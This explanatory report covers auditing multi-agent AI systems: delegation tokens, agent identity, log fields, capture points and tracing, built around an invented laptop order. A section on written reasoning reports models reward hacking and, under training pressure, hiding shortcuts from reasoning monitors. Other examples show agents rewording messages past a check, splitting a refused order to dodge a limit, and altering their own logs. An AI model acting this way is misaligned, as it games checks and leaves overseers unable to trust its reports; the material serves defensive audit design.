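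Prasad and colleagues propose such rules in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. A company would choose whether each recipient sees the whole chain, a selection of it or only the current actor. It would also choose what evidence supports the chain. In the "declared" version, recipients trust the authorization server to report the chain correctly. In the "verified" version, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, which gives an auditor evidence that does not depend entirely on that server.

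The verified version would make it harder for an agent to deny its part, but each agent would need a signing key and the company would have to keep the proofs. The proofs would not show whether the request was sensible. The draft also records branches in separate tokens, so if the purchasing agent contacts three suppliers at once, no single token contains the whole task.

Permissions also should not grow as work passes down the chain, so the finance agent should not be able to give a subagent more authority than it has itself. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft, observes that often only the issuer's policy enforces this limit, and the recipient cannot check it from the token.

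Tokens expire within minutes, so an auditor needs a lasting record of what they permitted. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a "delegation record" that contains who gave authority to whom, for what, and until when. In the paper's example, an agent lets a subagent send email for 29 minutes. A separate type of record covers changes such as approvals and revocations, so that an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Systems should log these details but not the usable token, because anyone who can read the log could copy the token and use it until it expires.

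These proposals are still too inconsistent for an auditor to assume that a field means the same thing everywhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the user is the subject of every token issued for a task, but their sample token has an agent as its subject and puts the user in another field. They describe the sample's field names as placeholders. McGuinness (2026) notes in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token or to mark each one's entity type. Until they do, a company should write down what its own fields mean and give that description to its auditors.

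Putting Maria's name in every token also creates a privacy risk. Flanagan worries that shared identifiers could let services connect a person's activities in different settings and work out what they were trying to do. An agent booking a trip might reveal a medical condition or a job interview. Jones et al. advise including as little personal data as possible and allow a pseudonym for the user. Company A could put a random number in the "sub" field and keep a protected list that links it to Maria. Investigators could still identify her, but only while the list exists and they can access it.

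### Giving the agent an identity of its own

Delegation works only if the purchasing agent can prove its identity. Storing a password or key in the agent's configuration is easy, but a thief could copy it. A better method is workload identity, in which the company's infrastructure identifies a running program by where and how it runs.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving programs verifiable identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator first specifies which program should receive an identity, for example by its container image and the account it runs under. When the purchasing agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine. That component uses information from the operating system or container platform to check whether the process matches the administrator's description. If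 it does, the agent receives a short-lived certificate or token with a name such as `spiffe://company-a.example/purchasing-agent`. SPIRE renews the certificate or token automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent secret in a file.

Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents. Their strength is tying an identity to a running program, but they do not examine what the program's model is doing. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has the right container image and gets a valid certificate. Ten copies of the purchasing agent would also normally share one name, and two different agents inside one process might too. The company therefore still needs its identifier for each run.

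Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends methods that also make the caller prove possession of a secret key. These methods stop a thief who copied only the token from a log, but probably not one who controls the agent's machine.

### Letting the company approve connections

MCP normally lets each tool server arrange its own authorization. Maria might connect her agent to a document store, approve the requested permissions and start working. Company A's identity team may never see that approval, which is one reason searches of token grants miss agents.

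MCP's optional enterprise-managed authorization extension has the company's identity system decide which connections to allow. Maria signs in there once. When her agent needs to use a tool server, the application running the agent requests a signed statement from the identity system, addressed to the tool server's authorization server. The identity system issues the statement if company policy allows this user and application to connect. The authorization server accepts the statement and returns an ordinary access token. The request to the identity system uses token exchange, and the statement has its own draft standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant.

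Company A gains a central record of approved connections and one place to block new ones. If it removes Maria's access to the document store, her agent cannot get another statement, although an access token it already holds may keep working until it expires. The record does not include tool calls. It lists Maria and the application, but if the application runs several agents, that is not enough to tell which one connected. The application and the tool server's side must both support the extension, and an employee can still bypass it with an API key or a tool server on a laptop.

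*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the one that already identifies the user. An agent token describes the agent, including its capabilities and limits. A delegation token links the user to the agent and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. An auditor could use the delegation token to check the terms of the permission as well as the names of the parties.

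The paper also suggests turning instructions in ordinary language into structured access rules that people can inspect. This addresses the difficulty that Maria thinks in terms of "40 laptops for the new office", while an access system needs specific resources and actions. But the translation can drop important details, such as the quantity if her request becomes a rule that the agent may order laptops. Somebody would need to compare the rule with her request before any agent acts, and the approval fatigue among Claude Code users suggests that this person should not have to do it fifty times a day. The paper describes a design and gives no evidence from companies that have used it.

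### When the owner leaves

All of these measures weaken when people change jobs. Suppose Daniel, who owns the purchasing agent, leaves Company A and the company closes his login the same day. If the agent was running under that login, it stops, and a colleague in a hurry may restart it with a shared key. If it has its own service account, it keeps buying equipment while the register still lists Daniel as its owner. Any API key that Daniel created with an outside service may also continue to work, because that service doesn't receive Company A's personnel records.

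Token exchange can prolong access too. According to Jones et al., an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and whether a cancellation carries over depends on the implementation. If Maria left and Company A cancelled her token, tokens that her agent had already obtained might remain valid. In one of the RFC's examples the new token lasts a minute, so the problem is small. If it lasted 24 hours, the agent could act for Maria until the day after she left.

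Company A can connect its personnel system to the register so that when Daniel leaves, his deputy is prompted to take over or suspend the agent. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems, which could help remove the agent's accounts. SCIM works only with systems that support it and accounts the company knows about. The expiry date in the register is a useful backstop, provided the agent's credentials stop working when nobody renews the entry.

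An auditor can test this without much technical knowledge. They can take the names of ten people who left in the past six months, look for agents those people owned or authorised, and check whether any credential is still active. An active credential shows that the company's procedure failed in that case, though it doesn't prove that anyone misused it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies don't yet have a finished NIST guide. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products. The paper's questions under "auditing and non-repudiation" include how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization. The project would also look at tracking where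 an agent's prompts and input data came from. That would matter for the laptop order, which can carry Maria's name even if text from a website caused the error.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a conference talk by one of its authors. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, announces a summary of the comments on a new resource hub and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. (The page writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI".)

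NIST's August post draws on those comments and on conversations with people in the field. In it, NIST criticises five practices: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts and relying too much on human approval. NIST mainly recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system operating it. This partly answers the question about human authorization. The post offers much less on tamper-proof logs, and NIST acknowledges that existing standards will need to develop further for agents.

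Companies that responded to a separate NIST request about agent security broadly agree with the recommendation. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among those that want agents to have distinct, verifiable identities. It also finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity services and would benefit if distinct identities were required, but that doesn't weaken the argument about Maria's borrowed login.

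On 27 October NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The August post had announced it as a guide to the identity and authorization principles that durable agent systems need. The concept paper promises a practice guide with example systems built and tested in NIST's laboratories, but neither post is that guide.

Standards for auditing delegation are at a similarly early stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on the subject. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan reports that a session took place at its later meeting in San Francisco. A company that starts now can rely on RFC 8693 and SPIFFE, but it should expect to change how it records chains of agents.

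NIST's project will at first cover agents inside an enterprise, where the company has more control over the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The project would cover the finance agent and the ledger, but it might not cover Company B's sales agent. Company B also has no automatic reason to trust a token that Company A issued.

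## Choosing what to record and where to capture it

An auditor can learn from a correct token and a carefully kept log that Company A's purchasing agent acted for Maria. But those two names don't show how many laptops the agent requested, whether anyone approved the order, or whether somebody later edited the log. A company has to decide in advance which of these facts to record.

### What an auditor has to establish

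Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor should be able to report at the end of an audit. This finding covers the action, its context, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part needs its own evidence, so the paper defines five corresponding dimensions of auditability, with two metrics for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
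|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields that the record contains for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of the task's phases, such as an approval or a retry, that appear in the record. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in time or steps |
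| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle. *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started the task. *Attribution chain depth*: average number of links an auditor can recover |
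| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | *Integrity strength*: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed). *Verification cost*: time it takes to check the whole record |

"Relevant actions" are actions that a rule might cover, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and delegations. The two metrics for a dimension can differ widely. For example, a log that records every tool call but not the arguments has full coverage and very low fidelity. If a log covers 90% of a task's phases, the missing phase might contain one step or a thousand.

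Lifecycle coverage is the least obvious dimension. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an email that an agent tries to send, and the agent then rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the procedure or kept rewording the message until it passed the check.

Policy checkability covers only "structural" rules, which a program can check from recorded fields, such as "This tool requires prior approval." It excludes rules that require somebody to interpret the text, such as "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer."

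### Scoring a log of the laptop order

Suppose an auditor has Maria's original message and both companies' logs. Five actions matter, and the auditor needs the caller, arguments, result and time of each.

| Action | Caller | Arguments | Result | Time | Fields present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve money | purchasing-agent | $48,000 | Reserved | 13:58 | 4 of 4 |
| Send the order to Company B | purchasing-agent | Missing | Missing | 14:00 | 2 of 4 |
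| Check stock | sales-agent | Missing | In stock | 14:01 | 3 of 4 |
| Call the order tool, which times out | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry | None |
| Call the order tool again | sales-agent | Missing | Order 8841 created | 14:02 | 3 of 4 |

The log contains four of the five actions, so the action coverage rate is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Record fidelity is the average over those four actions, which is (4/4 + 2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4) ÷ 4 = 75%.

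For the decidability rate, take four rules:

1. A registered agent must place the order. The auditor can check the caller.
2. The finance agent must reserve money before the order. The auditor can compare the times.
3. The order must be for the quantity that Maria requested. The auditor can't check this, because the order call has no arguments.
4. A manager must approve any order above $50,000. The auditor can't check this either, because the log contains neither the order's value nor any approvals.

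The rate is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. The auditor can't answer the one question in dispute, despite coverage of 80% and fidelity of 75%. The $48,000 reservation suggests that the purchasing agent still had the right quantity at 13:58, but the auditor can't trace the quantity after that.

Proposition 1 in the paper describes this problem. Every structural rule requires certain fields, and certain steps in the task could supply them. If one required field is missing from the records of all those steps, the result for that rule is "undecidable". This follows because an auditor can, by definition, decide a rule only if the records together contain every field it requires, and combining records doesn't produce a field that is missing from all of them.

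A million more entries in the same format would therefore not help decide the third rule. Adding arguments to the existing entries would settle it and raise fidelity to 94% and the decidability rate to 75%. Recording the call that timed out would bring coverage to 100% but leave both rules undecidable.

Nian and colleagues admit that the proposition is "not a deep result". It also depends on a strict meaning of "required". Under the fourth rule, a $48,000 order is allowed whether or not anyone approved it, so an auditor can check it from its value alone. For a $480,000 order, the auditor also needs to know whether someone approved it. A company should choose fields that let an auditor check the second kind of order.

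An empty approval field is ambiguous too. It may mean that nobody approved the order or that the system didn't record the approval. The paper treats the equivalent problem for missing phases as unsolved, and suggests marking when each phase starts and ends. For approvals, a company can make its software write "not requested" instead of leaving the field empty.

A company can't calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because the log doesn't show which actions are missing. To find them, it can run a test task whose steps it already knows, or compare the log with one from another system. It also has to decide what score is good enough, because the paper gives no thresholds.

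### What the scan of six projects measured

Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five dimensions on a deployed system. Their main evidence about existing agents is a security scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner, Agent Audit, examined the code without running it and reported 617 findings. It rated 269 of them critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it.

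The paper argues that such tools cannot produce trustworthy records of actions. This has some merit, because an attacker who controls a tool might also use it to change the log. But the scan did not measure whether the logs contained arguments, approvals or callers, and the number of security flaws in a project does not show how much it records.

Some of the 617 findings may not be real flaws. A later version of Agent Audit reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting then classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. The OpenClaw result is still a reason to doubt the paper's description of its scan as a "lower bound". Some of the paper's authors also built Agent Audit. The paper examined no commercial systems.

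The paper's proposed "Auditability Card" would be more direct evidence. On it, a supplier would disclose what its system provides under each of the five dimensions and what happens when logs are missing. A buyer could ask for the card and then check the answers with a test task.

### A minimum record for one tool call

A company can derive its record format from its rules by listing every field they require. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* is a reasonable starting point. It recommends logging the identity behind each request, the time, an identifier for the conversation or run, the user's input, the system's response, the sources the agent retrieved, policy decisions, and each tool's name, arguments, permissions and output. It doesn't mention retries, human approvals or the versions of the model and its instructions, all of which an auditor may need.

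A fuller record of the call that ordered Maria's laptops might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | call-7c22 | Lets other entries refer to this call |
| Task ID | task-5519 | Connects the call to the rest of the task |
| Start and end | 14:02:09 to 14:02:11 UTC | Puts the call in sequence |
| Agent and run | sales-agent, run 88 | Distinguishes copies of the same agent |
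| Acting for | Company A's purchasing agent | Continues the chain of responsibility |
| Tool and version | create_order, 3.2 | Identifies the code that interpreted the arguments |
| Arguments | Product LT-14, quantity 400, unit "each", $1,200 per unit | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| Permission used | orders.create | Shows what access the agent relied on |
| Policy decision | Allowed, rule set 18 | Identifies the rules in force at the time |
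| Approval | Not requested | Rules out a lost approval record |
| Outcome and result | Succeeded, order 8841 for 400 units | Shows what the tool reported doing |
| Attempt | 2, after call-7c21 timed out | Reveals possible duplicates |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, instructions version 41 | Identifies what produced the request |

The unit is recorded because the order tool might count in boxes of ten. Since the arguments contain "each" and the result contains 400, an auditor can rule out that the tool counted in boxes for this call.

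The log entry for a refused call needs the same fields, plus the rule that caused the refusal. Suppose Company B refuses any single order above 100 laptops, and the sales agent responds to a refusal by placing four orders of 100 each. If the log omitted the refusal, an auditor would see only four ordinary orders within the limit.

Retries can duplicate an order. If the order tool saves each order but replies too late, an agent that tries ten times to buy 40 laptops will have bought 400. Each log entry would show the correct quantity, so the auditor also needs to know that the ten calls were attempts at the same purchase.

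An approval record should contain the approver, the time and the text the approver saw on screen. A manager who clicked "allow" on a request to use the order tool may never have seen how much the agent would order. Keeping the approved text also lets an auditor check whether the agent changed the order afterwards.

Versions matter because a provider may update a model, or an administrator may edit the agent's instructions or the company's rules, between the order and the audit. The company also has to keep the output itself, because a model can give different outputs for the same input, so an auditor can't reliably reproduce the event from the versions alone.

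Writing an entry before the call as well as after it is also useful, because the first entry remains if the program crashes halfway through. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an "action audit trail" that adds entries before an action, after it and when it fails. The pattern calls for logging each tool call's parameters, but the sample code doesn't store them, so a developer who copied it unchanged would leave out the 400.

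### Five places to capture the record

The company also has to decide which system should write these entries. The agent's own runtime has the most context, but other systems may hold evidence that the agent can't easily change.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls, retries, approvals | Programs the agent starts outside the runtime, and the real effect in other systems | Yes, if it can run code or edit files with the runtime's permissions |
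| Gateway | Arguments, responses and policy decisions for calls that pass through | Calls by another route, and most of the conversation behind each call | Not normally, but it may be able to avoid the gateway |
| Receiving service | Requests that arrived and the changes they caused | Calls refused earlier, and the user's original request | Only if its login also permits changes to the log |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections on one machine | Work on other machines, and the business meaning of an action | Usually only with administrator rights |
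| Model provider | The input and output of each model call | Whether the runtime carried out the requested tool call, and any approvals outside the conversation | Not normally, but the runtime controls what the provider receives |

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records from inside the runtime. When the agent starts, the package wraps each of the agent's public functions. The wrapper writes a "start" event, runs the original function, and then writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the function fails. The package can also use OpenTelemetry to patch common software libraries, so that web requests and database queries produce records too.

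The package gives every event an identifier, a time, a trace ID and a label for one of three "surfaces". The operational surface covers function calls, the contextual surface covers requests to outside systems, and the cognitive surface covers the model's prompts, answers and written reasoning. Developers can use the package without changing the agent's own code, which makes it attractive to a company with many agents.

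AgentTrace suits debugging better than auditing. Its wrapper stores summaries of arguments and results, and a summary might leave out details such as a quantity. If logging fails, the agent keeps running, so it can act without leaving a record. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the local logs as append-only, but the package writes them from the agent's own process, so an agent that can run arbitrary code there could probably change them. They also say the overhead is low, but give no measurements.

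A gateway can keep its records outside the agent's process. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a checkpoint some of them built to intercept tool calls before they run. For each call, it stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and only 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak objection to recording every call. A gateway's records are useful even if it is never used to block calls.

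Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. It also relies on code inside the agent's program to pass calls on for checking, so an agent that writes and runs its own script might reach a service without Aegis intercepting anything.

Recording at the operating-system level can catch that script. *AgentSight* (2025) presents a system that uses eBPF to run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The system intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic, which can reveal what the agent asked the model. It also monitors the agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. An investigator can relate the two to see what the agent did on the machine after a particular exchange with the model.

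*Agent-Warden* (2026) is a more recent kernel-level system that tracks which processes an agent starts and which files they use. It handles short-lived programs that may keep running after the runtime's own trace has ended. In tests, tasks took 0.2% to 3.5% longer with the system running. It reconstructed the expected chain of events in the one scenario examined, which is weak evidence that it would work equally well across a company's agents.

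These methods are most useful for coding agents and others that work directly on files. They would add little to an audit of the laptop order, because the important change happened in Company B's database. A record of a network connection to the order tool doesn't show whether 400 was the right number. Company A also can't install such a system on a software supplier's machines.

The order tool's log is better evidence of what took effect, and it includes calls that bypassed the gateway. The model provider's records may help when the runtime has lost its own, but the provider decides how long to keep them and whether to share them. They also reflect only what the runtime sent, so if the runtime wrongly reports that an order succeeded, the provider's records will contain the same error.

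For actions with serious consequences, a company should probably record the full arguments in both the runtime and the receiving service, so that it can compare them to find where a value changed. If the incoming message contains 40 and the sales agent's call contains 400, the number changed inside Company B's agent. If both contain 40 but the database contains 400, the order tool is the likely cause. Comparing the number of calls in each record can also show how complete the logs are. If the order tool received 1,000 calls from agents last week and the runtimes recorded 970, 30 calls are missing from the runtime records.

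### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. A runtime can often record this text, and Yu wants an audit trail to include it to show why the agent acted. But the model generates its written reasoning just as it generates an answer, and the text may not describe what led to the action.

A model's written reasoning can still be very useful for diagnosis. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that an advanced model's reasoning commonly included explicit plans to subvert its assigned task. A second model with a simple prompt was very effective at using this text to detect "reward hacking", in which a model earns credit during training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning omits significant influences on the model.

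Training can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

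If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the direct pressure caused the decline in mentions.

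This was a small run, separate from any production model, so the percentages don't apply directly to a purchasing agent. Even at the end of the run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. An auditor should therefore read the reasoning, but give little weight to finding nothing suspicious in it. A company that trains its own agents should also avoid rewarding or penalising them for what they write in their reasoning.

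Companies that buy a model usually can't tell how its training affected its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what its reasoning contains, and that this went unnoticed at release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

Suppose the sales agent's reasoning mentions a discount that starts at 400 units. An investigator can search the model's input for that discount. If a tool returned it just before the quantity changed, the explanation becomes more plausible. If the discount appears nowhere in the input, the model may have invented it. The log should label the reasoning as text the model produced and store it separately from fields such as the policy decision, which another program can verify.

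### How much content to keep

Keeping every prompt, answer and tool result in full would be safest for a future investigation. The cost depends partly on how the company stores these records, because each model input repeats the conversation so far, and saving every input in full stores the same text many times.

For a task with 30 steps that each add 2,000 characters:

- Saving the full input each time: 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 characters
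- Saving each new piece once: 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 characters

The invented company's 600,000 calls a day would amount to 20,000 such tasks. At one byte per character, it would store about 6.8 terabytes a year by the first method and 0.44 by the second. The second method needs references that let an investigator rebuild each input exactly, including any text the runtime shortened or removed. Neither volume is large for a company of that size, although keeping the text quickly searchable costs more than storing it.

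Confidentiality is the harder problem. Full content may include customer records, salaries, contract terms and passwords that somebody pasted into a request. A central log puts all of this in one place and gives investigators and engineers access to data they might not otherwise see. Microsoft recommends encryption, access controls and explicit agreements about what to capture and keep. These agreements should weigh the needs of an investigation against privacy and legal duties, but Microsoft doesn't specify how to balance them.

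Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but say they haven't established which methods protect privacy while leaving enough evidence for an audit. Their Proposition 1 still gives a way to test a redaction filter. For example, a filter that hides every long number to protect bank accounts may also hide order numbers, which would make any rule that needs an order number undecidable.

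A log can also store a hash of a value, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from it, in place of the value itself. Someone can then check later whether a document matches the original without the log containing the document. But a plain hash offers almost no protection for short or predictable values such as quantities, because anyone who sees it can compute the hashes of 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches.

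A workable compromise is to keep two stores. For every action that changes something, the main log would record the fields that the company's rules require, such as the quantity, price, caller and approval. A second store, with far fewer readers, would hold the full conversations in encrypted form, and each log entry would link to the relevant text. Investigators would need a recorded reason to open the second store. Passwords and usable tokens should not be kept in either store.

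The company shouldn't save money by keeping full content for only a random sample of orders. A 1% sample would probably miss Maria's, just as a 1% review would. It could instead keep less about actions that only read data, but that can also lose evidence. If the stock check returned "minimum order 400" and nobody kept the reply, the investigator would lose the most likely explanation for the order.

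## Tracing one task through many agents and tools

Even with complete records, an investigator has to work out which entries belong to the same conversation. At 14:02 Company B's order tool may be handling calls from thirty conversations, and the logs of the sales agent and the inventory tool contain entries for all of them too. Matching entries by time is unreliable, because the machines' clocks may differ by a second or two and several customers may order the same product. A shared identifier would separate the conversations, but only if every program that works on a task receives and logs it.

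Distributed tracing is the usual way to arrange this:

1. The first program to handle a task generates a random trace ID. It also opens a span for its own work and gives that span an ID.
2. When it calls a second program, it sends both IDs with the request.
3. The second program opens a span with a new ID. It copies the trace ID and records the first program's span as the parent.
4. Each program sends its spans to a central store as they end.
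5. The store gathers the spans that have the same trace ID and uses the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree.

No program needs information about the whole task. The tree is also correct when the clocks are out of sync, because it depends on parent IDs, not timestamps.

### Reading a traceparent value

Programs from different suppliers have to write these IDs in the same way. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, puts them in a short string called `traceparent`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the MCP specification, gives this example:

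```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The hyphens separate four parts, all written in hexadecimal digits:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Which version of the format this is |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Identifies the whole task |
| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | Identifies the caller's current span |
| Flags | `01` | "Sampled": the caller may have recorded its span. `00` means it did not |

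The trace ID stays the same throughout the task, while the parent ID changes with each call. If the program that receives this string opens a span with the ID `b7ad6b7169203331` and then calls a database, it sends:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

A trace ID is random and contains no information about Maria or her order, so an investigator who starts from order 8841 needs a record with both the order number and the trace ID. The order tool is the natural place to write that record.

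Two optional values can travel with `traceparent`. The `tracestate` value holds data specific to a tracing product, and `baggage` holds a list of named values, such as a task number, that each program can pass to the next. Every recipient can read the baggage, so a company shouldn't put customer names in it.

### The laptop order as a tree

The part of the order that took place in Company B's systems might produce these eleven spans:

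```
invoke_agent sales-agent                      14:00:41 - 14:02:16
├── chat                                      14:00:42 - 14:01:03
├── tools/call check_stock (client)           14:01:04 - 14:01:05
│   └── tools/call check_stock (server)       14:01:04 - 14:01:05
│       └── read stock table                  14:01:04 - 14:01:05
├── chat                                      14:01:06 - 14:01:36
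├── tools/call create_order (client) TIMEOUT  14:01:38 - 14:02:08
├── tools/call create_order (client)          14:02:09 - 14:02:11
│   └── tools/call create_order (server)      14:02:09 - 14:02:11
│       └── write order 8841                  14:02:10 - 14:02:11
└── chat                                      14:02:12 - 14:02:16
```

Each "chat" span is one call to the model. A tool call has a client span from the program that made the call and a server span from the program that received it.

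An investigator can infer several things from the trace's structure alone. The runtime probably retried the order by itself, because there is no chat span between the two attempts to create it, and a retry chosen by the model would have required a model call. The first attempt has no server span, which suggests that the request never reached the order tool, although the tool's span might also have been lost. Only one span records an order being written, so a duplicate is unlikely to explain the 400.

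The second chat span is the best place to start, because the model chose the arguments for `create_order` in that step. If the span's input contains 40 and its output contains 400, the model changed the number. But the tree includes these figures only if someone has configured the tracing software to record them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

The names in the tree follow OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, an agreed vocabulary for operations and their attributes. Without it, one supplier's software might record "agent_run" and another's "bot_session", and a search for agent activity would have to include both. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent` for giving work to an agent and `execute_tool` for running a tool. Tool calls over MCP have span names that begin with `tools/call`, but their operation attribute is still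 `execute_tool`.

These are the attributes that matter most for an audit:

| Attribute | In the laptop order | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | invoke_agent, chat or execute_tool | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | sales-agent and its version | When available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation with Company A's agent | When available |
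| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested and the one that answered | When available |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | create_order | On tool calls |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Quantity 400 | Only if the company allows it |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Company A's message and the conversation so far | Only if the company switches it on |

OpenTelemetry makes recording message content opt-in, mainly because the content is sensitive and often long. A company that installs tracing software and keeps the default settings will therefore record the whole tree but not the number 400.

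Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes the three choices for recording content: leave it out, put it in the span's attributes, or store it elsewhere and keep only a reference in the span. Putting content in the attributes is convenient, but anyone who can open the trace can read it. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or high volumes. This fits well with keeping full conversations in a second store that few people can open. Greptime sells a database for this kind of data, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of its enthusiasm for storing more of it.

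None of these attributes records Maria's name, an approval or a policy decision, so Company B would have to add its own fields for those.

OpenTelemetry also gives the conventions the status "Development", which means that names and structures may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers to the new repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`.

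Changes to attribute names can split a company's records. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells makers of older tracing software to keep producing the old names until a user opts in to the new ones. Two of Company B's services might therefore record the same model supplier under different attribute names, and a search for one name would miss the other service's calls. Greptime considers it a reasonable bet to build on the conventions now, which seems right for debugging. But for records that an auditor may read in five years, a company should choose its own field names, keep them constant, and note which version of the conventions each service used.

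### What MCP changed in July 2026

The spans of an agent and a tool server join into one tree only if the trace ID is passed between them. Until this year, the MCP specification had no rule about where in a message to put it. *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) proposed the plain names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which MCP's C# developer kit and several other products already used. Cole worried that some developers would follow MCP's usual naming rule and write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead, and that traces would break between systems that used different names.

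The revision of 28 July 2026 reserves the three plain names. They go in `_meta`, the part of an MCP message that holds information about the request itself. The second call to the order tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_order",
    "arguments": {
      "product": "LT-14",
      "quantity": 400,
      "unit": "each",
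      "unit_price_usd": 1200
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` near the top is of little use for tracing. A sender can reuse a number once the earlier request has been answered, so "2" may appear in the logs hundreds of times a day.

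The same revision deprecates MCP's logging feature, through which a tool server could send log messages to the agent's runtime. The runtime could discard these messages, so the feature was never an audit log. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that the feature duplicated mature tools and added complexity for little value. According to the documentation of MCP's Python developer kit, nothing in the protocol replaces it. Developers should now use OpenTelemetry or, for a server on the same machine, the program's standard error output.

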